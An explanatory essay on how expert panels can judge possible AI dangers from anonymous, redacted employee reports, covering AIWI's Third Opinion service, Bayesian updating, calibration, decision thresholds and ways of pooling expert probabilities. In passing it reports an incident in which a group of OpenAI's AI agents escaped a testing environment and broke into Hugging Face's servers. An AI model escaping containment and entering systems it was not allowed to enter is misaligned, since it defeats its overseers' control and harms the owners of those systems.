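# How expert panels can judge possible AI dangers from redacted, anonymous reports

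## The task of judging a practice from a redacted, anonymous description

Employees of AI companies sometimes see a practice at work that worries them and can't tell whether the worry is justified. The people who could tell them often work elsewhere, and employees usually can't give them the full story because a confidentiality agreement forbids it or the details would reveal who is asking. One option is to remove the revealing details and send the rest to a panel of outside experts through an intermediary. The panel must then judge whether the practice is dangerous without knowing which company it concerns, who is describing it, or several facts that would normally decide the matter.

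The employee is the *reporter* and the go-between is the *intermediary*. *Redaction* means leaving out details to protect the reporter or a secret. The panel's answer, which may be a category or a probability, is the *verdict*. No study has yet followed the whole procedure, from a redacted description to a verdict later checked against the facts. The evidence on how reliable such verdicts are, and on how to combine the judgments of several experts, comes instead from probability theory, laboratory experiments, forecasting records and the panels that other professions use.

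### How Third Opinion works

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project founded in Berlin, runs a service of this kind called Third Opinion. It opened on 12 December 2024, according to the press release *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), which was issued under the Initiative's former name, OAISIS.

AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a procedure in which the reporter first writes a question that contains nothing confidential. The reporter submits it over Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The submission form is built on GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms use for anonymous tips. The service keeps no email addresses, so the reporter must log back in every few days to check for a reply. Staff then arrange an anonymous call to refine the question. They ask what type of organisation the reporter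 works for so that they can exclude experts with ties to it, but they do not need its name.

The service then recruits experts for each question, as it has no standing panel. The reporter can nominate candidates, and the experts accept confidentiality terms before they see anything. By default, the reporter does not learn who they are. Gathering the answers can take several weeks. The staff then send them to the reporter and relay follow-up questions in both directions. If there is time and everyone consents, the staff can add a Delphi round, in which the experts see one another's answers anonymously and revise their own. The reporter decides what to do next, and the service deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

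To show how a question is rewritten, AIWI uses an invented employee, Tom, whose company does not publish its "evals" (tests of what a model can do). Tom first asks whether the company should publish them, but an expert can't say much about that without knowing the company. After the call, the question is instead what considerations should decide whether a lab publishes its evals, in which circumstances it should or shouldn't, and what leading labs have done in public. AIWI describes this as asking along "thresholds", and offers templates for other subjects, such as which patterns would indicate a problem and which signs would call for immediate escalation. The experts give Tom a rule, which he applies himself to facts they never saw.

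This is a neat solution, but it leaves some of the work to Tom, who felt unable to judge the matter himself. He has to decide which side of the threshold his own company falls on. The solution also helps only with facts that the reporter knows and is hiding. If another team runs the safeguards and Tom has never seen them, he knows no more about them than the experts do.

AIWI does not guarantee that an assessment will be correct ("our experts are human") or that it can find an expert at all. It advises the reporter, publishes no finding about the company, and instructs experts never to advise anyone to break a contract. In AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, a five-step outline of its help, lawyers enter only at the third step, for people who are still worried after hearing from the experts. AIWI hopes the experts will reassure many of them, and says that it shares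 with the companies an interest in preventing false alarms. That is reasonable, but a mistaken reassurance would be hard to detect. The reporter drops the matter, the service deletes the conversation, and probably nobody finds out that the experts were wrong, so the service will struggle to build a record of how often its answers are right.

### Why reporters leave details out

Confidentiality duties are the plainest reason to redact a report. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) bars retaliation against employees who raise concerns, including concerns about AI safety, and points to an anonymous reporting line opened in April 2024. Employees may also go to government agencies. But current and former employees are still prohibited from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. So a reporter who sends an unredacted account to an independent researcher rather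 than a government agency probably cannot count on the policy. Yet AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates this policy the most comprehensive among companies building the most advanced models.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that US protections for private-sector employees mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, while many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, does cover danger, but according to the article only above a "catastrophic" level of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The article is advocacy, since it argues for new legislation, and Koch is a co-founder of AIWI. The gap it describes still matters for people who would use Third Opinion, because someone who is unsure whether a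 practice is dangerous at all can hardly rely on a protection that requires it to be catastrophic. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing broader protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

Reporters also fear being identified. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* includes a case from February 2026 in which a single unnamed source told journalists how OpenAI looked for leakers. According to the source, the security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, then fed it news articles to work out who had had access to the leaked information. Removing a reporter's name is weak protection against that kind of search, because a number that only six people know narrows the suspects to six. Third Opinion therefore asks reporters to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question, and suggests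 disguising their writing style with a language model run on a private computer. But it also asks them to be as specific as they can, because vague questions get generic answers. These requests conflict most over facts that few people know, which are often the ones the panel most needs.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows what employees fear, although the reasons for it are contested. The company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information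 and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disagree. Korbak says the company told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to examine the incident. He says that talking to METR was his job. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports Wang's account that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

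In their joint letter, which ABC News quotes, the researchers say that Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Whether OpenAI objected to that sharing or to something else is not public. Either way, an employee who redacts material cannot be sure that the employer will consider the redaction sufficient.

Insiders do speak anonymously in some numbers. Of 30 selected anonymous cases that AIWI tracked between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 concerned AI safety. That label applies only loosely to some of the 16, which include slow progress on data-centre deals and subpoenas sent to OpenAI's critics. These were mostly disclosures to the press, and a matter that no journalist reported was unlikely to be included. The figures therefore do not show how many questions Third Opinion received or how often employees see something dangerous. AIWI reviewed more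 than 70 cases, named and anonymous, published 22 of them, and did not ask the companies to corroborate the accounts.

A panel might have to judge practices like those reported at OpenAI in April 2025. Eight people familiar with the company's testing said it had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions of the models than the ones it released. Readers of that story could look up what else was public about OpenAI, but a panel working from a redacted report would not know which company to look up.

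### An example: a model in use before its tests are complete

Suppose an employee of an unnamed developer says that colleagues are using a new model inside the company before its safety tests are finished. The employee withholds the model's abilities because they are a trade secret, the safeguards because describing them might identify the team that built them, and the number of users because it might identify the company. But the danger depends on all three. The same report could describe five people drafting memos with a weak model or two thousand engineers letting a strong one run code on the company's servers, which would be far more dangerous.

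"Is it dangerous?" combines three questions about this case: whether it happened as described, how likely it is to lead to harm, and whether a risk of that size is acceptable. If an expert answers all three with one number, that number is hard to interpret. Suppose one expert thinks the description is 20% likely to be accurate, and that harm is 50% likely if it is. Another thinks the description is 80% likely to be accurate, and that harm is 12.5% likely if it is. If harm from this source is impossible unless the description is accurate, both arrive at a 10% chance of harm, even though they disagree about both the accuracy of the description and the likelihood of harm if it is accurate. The next step that would help is checking the report for the first expert, and finding out more about the model for the second.

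Whether the described practice happened matters a great deal to a regulator or journalist who receives the verdict second-hand. It matters less when the verdict goes only to the reporter, who was there, though even the reporter may have misunderstood, for instance if another team had already completed the tests.

The likelihood of harm needs a definition that somebody could later check. Harm could be defined, for example, as the model in internal use entering a computer system within twelve months that nobody authorised it to enter. The Hugging Face break-in shows that such events happen, but one event is little evidence of how often. A reckless practice can also go on for years without causing an accident, so a definition based on outcomes could miss it. The organisers might instead ask how likely it is that reviewers with all the facts would call the practice unsafe. That question could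 be settled sooner, but it would mean treating the judgement of another group of fallible experts as the truth.

Whether the risk is acceptable depends on what people stand to lose and gain, and knowledge of AI gives an expert no special authority to judge that. It is better to estimate the probability without considering acceptability, and to consider acceptability afterwards, when someone has to decide what to do.

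The experts can also handle a missing fact by giving a *conditional verdict*, a separate answer for each value the fact might have. They might put the chance of an unauthorised break-in at 30% if the model is good at hacking and nobody monitors it, and at 1% otherwise. If they think that combination is 20% likely, their overall figure is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or 6.8%. A reporter who knows the facts can use the figure that applies instead of the average.

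### Scoring the verdicts

To say that a panel is reliable, one needs a set of its verdicts and the true answers. If 10 of 100 redacted reports of the same general type later prove to describe dangerous practices, the *base rate* is 10%. This is how common dangerous cases are before anyone considers the details of a particular one. An expert should then adjust that estimate up or down according to the details' likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely those details are if the practice is dangerous than if it is not. For early internal use of a model, the base rate is itself a guess, because calculating it requires knowing how often developers do this and how often it ends badly, and most of that information is available only inside the companies.

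*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a panel gives ten reports a 20% chance of being dangerous and two of them are, it is calibrated at that level, though ten reports are far too few to establish this. Calibration alone doesn't make a panel useful. A panel that knew the base rate was 10% and gave that probability for every one of the 100 reports would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone find the dangerous ones.

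The panel that always says 10% lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to dangerous cases than to safe ones. A second panel might pick out 20 of the 100 reports as suspicious, 8 of them truly dangerous, and give each 40%. It gives 2.5% to each of the other 80, of which 2 are dangerous. This panel is also calibrated, but it discriminates better. If one dangerous and one safe report are drawn at random, it ranks them correctly 83% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for the first panel.

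The *Brier score* rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if dangerous, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A verdict of 40% on a dangerous practice scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and the same verdict on a safe one scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. The comparison below includes the two panels and a third, which picks out the same 20 reports but gives much higher probabilities of danger throughout.

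| Panel | Verdict on the 20 suspicious reports (8 dangerous) | Verdict on the other 80 (2 dangerous) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Calibrated and discriminating | 40% | 2.5% | 0.07 |
| Same ranking, alarmed | 90% | 50% | 0.30 |

The alarmed panel discriminates exactly as well as the second panel but gets by far the worst score. The gap between the first two panels is also small. When dangerous cases are rare, a panel can get a respectable Brier score while barely distinguishing them from the rest, so the score means little until one compares it with the score from using the base rate alone.

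### When a warning is worth its cost

A probability does not say what to do. For that one needs the *decision threshold*, the probability of danger above which a warning is worth its cost, and it follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm (a warning about a safe practice) and *M* the cost of a miss (silence about a dangerous one), and let *p* be the probability that the practice is dangerous. Warning is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Silence is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Warning is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

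*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising the alarm is 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6, or about 17%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and if a miss is a hundred times as bad, it falls to about 1%. So someone can think a practice is probably harmless and still be right to raise the alarm.

At a warning threshold of 1/6, the three panels differ much more than their Brier scores suggest. If a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a miss a penalty of 5, the panel that always says 10% gets a total penalty of 50, because it never triggers a warning and misses all ten dangerous practices. The calibrated, discriminating panel triggers 20 warnings, of which 12 are false, and misses two dangerous practices, for a total of 22. The alarmed panel ranks the reports well but puts all of them above the threshold, so taking its probabilities at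 face value gives a total of 90, which is worse than having no panel and issuing no warnings.

The formula holds only if a correct warning does no harm itself and prevents all the harm from the danger, and neither is safe to assume here. If a warning prevents the harm only half the time, the threshold in the five-to-one case rises from 1/6 to 2/7, about 29%. If a warning does harm *F* whether or not the danger is real, as it might for a reporter who could lose a job either way, the threshold becomes *F*/*M*, or 1/5. The harms also fall on different people. Losing the job matters a lot to the reporter but hardly at all to the public, and a delayed product matters mostly to the company. If a panel builds its own weighting of these harms into its verdict without saying so, the verdict is less useful to everyone who weighs them differently.

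In the case of the employee whose colleagues are using the untested model, the panel's overall figure was 6.8%. A regulator who had only that figure and used a threshold of 1/6 would take no action, because 6.8% is well below it. But the employee may know that the model is good at hacking and that nobody is monitoring it. The relevant figure is then 30%, which is above the same threshold and warrants a warning.

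## What can be inferred from an incomplete report by an unknown source

An ideal judge would start from the base rate and ask how far the report should move it. Take "dangerous" to mean that reviewers with all the facts would call the practice unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the practice is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe:

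odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

If the base rate of danger is 10%, the odds before the report are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. If such a report is four times more likely when the practice is dangerous than when it is safe, the odds after it are 4 to 9. The probability of danger is then 4/13, or about 31%.

Suppose there are 1,000 practices, 100 of them dangerous, and employees report 20% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. The panel receives 20 justified reports and 45 unjustified ones, so about 31% of the reports are justified. The share is this low, even though dangerous practices are four times as likely to be reported, because safe practices are much more common.

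The likelihood ratio compares how often such a report would arrive if the danger were real with how often it would arrive if it were not. A convincing report can still have a low ratio. Technical fluency, for example, shows that the reporter knows the field, but people who know the field can also worry about practices that are safe. Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, so any ratio a panel uses is a judgement. Experts who write down their ratio and their base rate separately can at least see which of the two they disagree about.

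### What anonymity does to the likelihood ratio

Anonymity lets people lie without consequences, but it also makes telling the truth safer, so its effect on the likelihood ratio depends on who would otherwise have stayed silent. Suppose 10% of practices are dangerous, and anonymity raises reporting of dangerous practices from 20% to 60%, because frightened employees come forward, and reporting of safe ones from 5% to 10%. The ratio rises from 4 to 6, and a report now implies a 40% chance of danger. If anonymity instead raises the two rates to 40% and 20%, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance of danger is 18%. The panel still learns of twice as many dangerous practices as it would without anonymity, but each report is weaker evidence.

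There is a theoretical argument for expecting the second outcome. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a witness who may accuse a potential offender before a judge. The witness wants offences punished, fears retaliation if the accusation fails, and may have a private grudge against the potential offender or sympathy for them. In the simplest version, with one witness, fear of retaliation means that the witness needs a stronger grudge to make an accusation, and the increase is the same whether or not there was an offence.

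Some illustrative numbers show what follows. Let grudges have a normal distribution, and let the wish to punish a real offence count for as much as one standard deviation of grudge. Without retaliation, 84% of those who saw an offence accuse, and so do 50% of those who saw nothing, which gives a ratio of only 1.7. If fear raises the bar by two standard deviations, the figures fall to 16% and 2.3%, and the ratio rises to 7. Fear silences most of the true witnesses, but it filters out the false ones even more thoroughly. (This holds the chance of conviction fixed. In the full model the judge and the offender adapt as well.)

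I would be wrong to carry this straight over to AI companies, one might say, and there are two good reasons for caution.

People who make true accusations may face more retaliation than those who make false ones, because a company with something to hide has more reason to hunt for someone who described it accurately. Where that is so, anonymity mostly brings in true reports. A service like Third Opinion returns its verdict only to the reporter, so someone with a grudge gains little by deceiving the experts unless the verdict will go on to a journalist or a regulator. Honest misunderstanding is probably a more common source of error in such a service, and making reporting easier would also bring in more mistaken reports.

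*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes an experiment that shows how unfounded reports can reduce the response to founded ones. Participants played employers who could misbehave, employees who could report them and prosecutors who could investigate. When any report protected an employee from dismissal, employees reported more of the real misbehaviour, but unproductive employees also filed unfounded claims to keep their jobs. Prosecutors responded less to reports, and misbehaviour did not fall as predicted. When only a verified report earned protection, employees made far fewer unfounded claims and employers misbehaved less. An anonymous service largely removes the motive for those unfounded claims, because an employer cannot be barred from dismissing a reporter whom nobody can name. If other motives led people to file unfounded reports, however, the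 effect on whoever reads the reports would be the same.

How authorities respond to reports also affects who sends them. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies an agent who can threaten to retaliate against a monitor if the authorities intervene. If they intervene only after a report, the agent can infer from any intervention that somebody reported, and an authority that responds too readily ends up receiving no reports. The authority can weaken that inference by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not intervening after one. Suppose that employees report 10% of companies, and a regulator inspects 90% of those and 30% of the rest. An inspected company can then infer only a 25% chance that anyone reported it. The drawback is that some inspections are unnecessary and some reports get no response. Keeping a panel's verdict private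 avoids the problem until someone acts on the verdict, but the problem would return if a regulator visibly acted on every alarming one.

Deliberately distorting the reports themselves is less suitable for a panel. Chassang and Zehnder, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, examine surveys in which the organisers distort some of the answers, so that no recorded answer proves what an informant said. This improved the flow of information in their laboratory experiments. The method makes sense for estimating how common a problem is across many employees. But if an intermediary turned 10% of silences into reports, the reporting rates of 20% and 5% would become 28% and 14.5%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.9. A panel judging a single case has no other answers to average out the distortion with.

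### Two reports and the silence of colleagues

If a second employee sends a similar report, and each report independently has a likelihood ratio of 4, together they multiply the odds of danger by 16, raising its probability from 10% to 64%. But if both employees heard the story from the same colleague, and the second would have repeated it whether or not it was true, the second report has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 31%, where the first report left it. The second report's ratio is how much more likely that report is if the danger is real than if it isn't, given that the first report already exists.

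An anonymous panel often can't tell which situation it is in, and a small doubt does surprising damage. Use the earlier reporting rates of 20% and 5%, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the second report merely echoes the first. The combined ratio is then

(0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 7.7

and the probability of danger is 46%, well below 64%. At a 50% chance of an echo it is 34%, hardly more than one report would give. Pairs of reports are much more common when one causes the other, so the arrival of a pair is itself evidence of a common origin. The intermediary can help a great deal here by asking each reporter how they learned of the practice, and passing on only whether the routes were separate.

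Being the first to report can also make an allegation more credible. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) assumes that true victims and false accusers stand to gain and lose the same things by reporting, but that a true victim of a repeat offender thinks it more likely that another victim exists. True victims are therefore more willing to speak early, hoping others will follow, so early reports deserve more belief than late ones. Lee and Suen also consider Callisto, a system that holds allegations back until two people have named the same person, and conclude that two reports from such a system are less credible than two made in the open. In Pei and Strulovici's model, by contrast, a true witness expects to be alone, because the offender deliberately limits the number of offences. A whole team could see early internal use of an AI model, which makes it closer to Lee and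 Suen's case, unless the company tells only a few people.

Often no colleague confirms the report. If colleagues would confirm 40% of true reports and 5% of false ones, their silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.95 and lowers the probability of danger from 31% to 22%. But the true figure may be much lower than 40%. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) presents a model of Britain's National Health Service in which colleagues who privately believe a report stay silent because giving evidence would expose their own conduct to scrutiny. If such fear cuts confirmation of true reports to 10%, silence lowers the probability only to 30%. Legal protection for the original reporter doesn't remove this fear, because it doesn't protect the colleagues.

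In Ercole's model, managers inherit files that label earlier reports "unsubstantiated" without explaining why, so each new manager rationally trusts the next report a little less. A panel that took its base rate from a company's own complaint files would inherit the same error.

### When silence about a detail is informative

The employee in the running example has left out the model's abilities, its safeguards and the number of users. A suspicious reader might assume the worst about each. Economists have a respectable argument for doing so, called *unravelling*, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a classic version.

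Milgrom's example is a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A salesman with a product of quality 10 will prove it, because otherwise buyers couldn't distinguish it from worse ones. Buyers then know that silence means 9 at most, so a salesman with a 9 proves that too, and the reasoning continues down to 1. In equilibrium, buyers assume anything withheld is as bad as it could be, and the salesman discloses everything relevant.

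The argument holds only if the silent party gains from good news and can prove it freely, and if the listener notices that something is missing. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then sends the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those sent. Similarly, someone who wants to raise the alarm in a short report would choose the most alarming facts. The omitted facts should then be less alarming than those included, which is the opposite of what the suspicious reader concludes.

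What the panel can infer from a missing detail therefore depends on who left it out. In the running example, the employee left out the company's safeguards. The company hasn't refused to describe them to the panel, because nobody has asked it and it doesn't know the panel exists. The employee couldn't describe them without breaching confidentiality and risking identification, whatever the details were. If the employee would have been equally likely to omit the safeguards whether or not they worked, the likelihood ratio of the omission is 1, and the panel should infer nothing from it about whether they work.

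The size of the possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose the practice has a 6% chance of being dangerous if the safeguards work and a 56% chance if they don't, and that the two are equally likely before anyone considers the omission. Three readings of the same gap give very different answers:

| Reading of the omission | Likelihood ratio for failed safeguards | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
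| A company free to speak is hiding bad news | 5 | 48% |
| Confidentiality forces the silence | 1 | 31% |
| A reporter free to speak is leaving out reassuring news | 1/5 | 14% |

Omitting a detail to protect a reporter's identity can still hint at what the detail was. "The usual monitoring is running" identifies nobody, but only six people might know that "someone switched the monitoring off last Tuesday." A careful reporter would be more likely to redact the second statement, so a gap could suggest bad news. An intermediary can prevent this by deciding in advance which categories of detail every reporter must omit. Otherwise, it can ask whether the reporter withheld a detail or never knew it, and whether they would have withheld it whatever it showed.

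### Finding the fact that decides the verdict

Once the panel has decided that the omission tells it nothing, it still has to deal with the missing fact. The weighted average of the two conditional verdicts is

P(danger) = 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.31

The weights must account for the report itself. If safeguards work at 80% of developers, and reports like this one are four times as likely where they fail, the odds of failure rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which gives the 0.5. An expert who used the original 80% would ignore part of the evidence and get 16%.

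At the decision threshold of 1/6, a probability of 31% calls for a warning. So does 56%, but 6% doesn't. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 5, the expected costs are:

| What the panel knows | Probability of danger | Cost of warning | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the safeguards | 31% | 0.69 | 1.55 |
| They work | 6% | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| They fail | 56% | 0.44 | 2.80 |

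If the panel doesn't know whether the safeguards work, its best choice is to warn, with an expected loss of 0.69. If it could find out, it would stay silent half the time and warn the other half, with an average loss of (0.30 + 0.44)/2 = 0.37. Finding out would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.32, about a third of the loss from a false alarm, so this is the question the panel should send back through the intermediary.

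An expert's curiosity is a poor guide to which questions are worth asking. For example, an expert might want to know the number of users. If the probability of danger were 40% with many users and 22% with few, the panel would recommend a warning either way, because both figures are above 1/6. The answer would make the panel better informed but wouldn't change its decision, and it might help the company find the reporter.

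The answer also has to be reliable. If the reporter would be right about the safeguards 90% of the time, the value of asking falls from 0.32 to 0.17. At 80% it is only 0.02, because an assurance that the safeguards work would still leave a 16% chance of danger, just under the threshold. So "Do the safeguards work?" is a weak question for someone outside the safeguards team. A better one is "Has anyone tried to get this model past its monitoring, and did they succeed?", because the reporter is more likely to have seen that.

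The panel needs to send a question back only when the reporter doesn't know the answer but could find out, or when the verdict is for someone else. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* supports channels that let investigators question a reporter who stays anonymous. Experts who disagree should easily agree to ask. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove that, roughly, when two people start from different probabilities, each expects better evidence to move the other closer to their own starting point. An alarmed expert and a relaxed one can therefore both want to see the result of the same test, each expecting it to persuade the other.

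### One probability or a range

All these calculations assumed a base rate of 10%, but nobody knows whether that is right. If an expert can say only that the base rate is between 2% and 20%, the same report, with a likelihood ratio of 4, leads to a probability anywhere from 7.5% to 50%. Should the expert give that range or choose a single number?

The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory behind the first option under the name *imprecise probability*. The theory can be interpreted in terms of bets on a ticket that pays $1 if the practice is dangerous. The lower probability is the highest price at which the expert would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. An expert with a single probability of 31% would buy at any price below 31 cents and sell at any price above. An expert with a range of 7.5% to 50% would do neither between 7.5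 and 50 cents. The argument for allowing this is that they don't know enough to do either. Readers can't tell from a single figure of 31% whether it is based on hundreds of past cases or on a guess.

The main objection to giving a range is that somebody still has to decide whether to warn. The threshold of 1/6 lies inside the range, so the range doesn't settle the decision. The panel could go by the upper end, but with evidence this thin it would then warn about nearly everything. A report can also leave a range unchanged. An expert who starts from total ignorance, with a base rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, will still have that range after any report whose likelihood ratio is finite and above zero. A panel that always gave that range would never be wrong, which would make its judgments hard to score.

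One argument for giving ranges is that they can show a regulator that the evidence doesn't settle the question, so the regulator knows to look for more before acting. But an expert who uses single probabilities can reach the same advice by calculating how much a missing fact would improve the decision, as above. If they think base rates of 2% and 20% are equally likely, they can average them to 11% and get 33% after the report. The equal weights are hard to justify, though acting at all implies some weighting.

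Working backwards from the threshold makes the decision easier. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability after the report exceeds 1/6 whenever the base rate exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. The experts therefore need only judge whether more than about one in twenty practices of this type is dangerous. They needn't agree on whether the base rate is 8% or 18%, since both lead to a warning. They can then give a single probability for scoring and state how low the base rate would have to be to change their advice.

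The panel needs to treat uncertainty about the safeguards, which moves the estimate between 6% and 56%, differently from uncertainty about the base rate. Someone at the company may know whether the safeguards work, but perhaps nobody knows the base rate. If the panel reported "6% to 56%" as a range, a reader could easily take it for general uncertainty and miss that the reporter might settle the matter by answering one question.

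## Rules for combining the panel's judgments

Suppose an intermediary asks five experts how likely it is that the early internal use of the untested model is dangerous, and they answer 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80. Third Opinion would pass such answers on to the reporter, who may not know how to interpret five numbers this far apart, and a regulator would probably want a single figure. Several standard rules can combine the answers into one figure, but their results sometimes differ enough to determine whether anyone raises the alarm.

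### Averages and outliers

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the average is 1.80/5 = 0.36. Organisers can instead give more weight to experts who scored well on earlier questions, but equal weights make the rules easier to compare. The *median* is the middle answer, 0.30.

The *logarithmic pool* averages the logarithms of the experts' odds. With equal weights, this amounts to multiplying the odds together and taking the *n*th root:

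*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and then *P* = *O*/(1 + *O*)

The experts' odds are 1/9, 1/4, 3/7, 2/3 and 4. Their product is about 0.032, the fifth root of that is 0.50, and converting back to a probability gives 0.50/1.50, or 0.33.

So far the choice hardly matters. It matters more when one expert becomes very sure:

| Change to the answers | Mean | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
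| None | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| The highest answer rises from 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| The highest answer rises from 0.80 to 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The lowest answer falls from 0.10 to 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The last row is worrying because one very confident expert pulls the logarithmic pool just below the decision threshold of 1/6, even though the other four all favour a warning. An expert who answers exactly 0 would force the pool to 0 whatever the others thought. Organisers who use this rule should therefore limit how extreme an answer can be. A floor of 0.01 would have kept the pool at 0.24.

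The median has the opposite weakness, since it stays at 0.30 however high the fifth expert's estimate goes. This helps if the fifth expert misread the report, but not if they are the only one who has worked on this type of safeguard. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) covers a compromise, trimming the extremes before averaging, but here it also gives 0.30 and has the same problem. The intermediary can't tell from the 0.80 alone whether the expert is mistaken or better informed, so they should ask for the expert's reasons. The organisers should also choose the rule before they see any answers, because someone who has seen them can often pick a rule that produces the verdict they want.

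Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare the rules by the requirements they satisfy. When there are more than two possibilities, the linear pool is the only rule that leaves unanimous opinions unchanged and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second property prevents the question writer from changing an answer by splitting the alternatives differently.

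The logarithmic pool lacks that protection, as an example in *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows. In it, exactly one of three possibilities must be true, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds separately for each possibility gives 32.5% each, which adds up to only 97.5%. Pooling over the complete list of possibilities and rescaling brings the total to 100%, but the result for one possibility can then depend on how finely the rest are divided. The problem doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no question.

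Dietrich and List point out in favour of the logarithmic pool that it gives the same result whether the experts take in new shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the five experts agree that the report has a likelihood ratio of 4 but put the base rate at roughly 3%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 50%. Updating each base rate and then taking the mean gives 36%, while averaging first and then updating gives 44%. The logarithmic pool gives 33% in either order. If the reporter answers a follow-up question after the experts have finished, and everyone agrees how strong the new evidence is, the intermediary can therefore update the pooled figure without going back to the panel.

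### Voting on danger

A panel could also vote, but the same estimates can produce opposite results depending on the question. If the question is whether the practice is more likely than not to be dangerous, only the expert at 0.80 votes yes, and the panel votes no by 4 to 1. If the question is whether the probability of danger exceeds 1/6, only the expert at 0.10 votes no, and the panel favours a warning by 4 to 1.

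With an odd number of voters, a majority puts the danger above a threshold exactly when the median probability is above it. The median here is 0.30, so a majority puts the danger above 1/6 but not above 1/2. Asking whether the danger is "more likely than not" sets the threshold at 1/2, even though the question sounds neutral. An organiser who wants a vote has to choose the threshold first. Collecting probabilities is better, because people with different thresholds can use the same answers.

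### Why averages can be too timid

Even when every expert is calibrated, their average usually isn't. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) contains an example that carries over easily to a panel. Two experts judge 90 reports in three batches of 30:

| Batch | Expert A | Expert B | Average | Share truly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
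| Last 30 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from calibration alone. Expert A gives 2/3 only to the last batch, so 20 of those 30 reports must be dangerous, and expert B's answers imply the same for the first batch. Expert A also gives 1/3 to the first two batches together, so 20 of those 60 must be dangerous. The first batch contains all 20, so the middle batch has none. When both experts say 1/3, the practice is never dangerous, and when they disagree, it is dangerous two times in three. The average isn't extreme enough in either case because each expert sees a pattern that the other misses.

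Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not decisive enough. *Forecast combinations* notes that greater variety among the forecasters can make this worse, which is a problem for organisers who recruit a varied panel and then take the mean.

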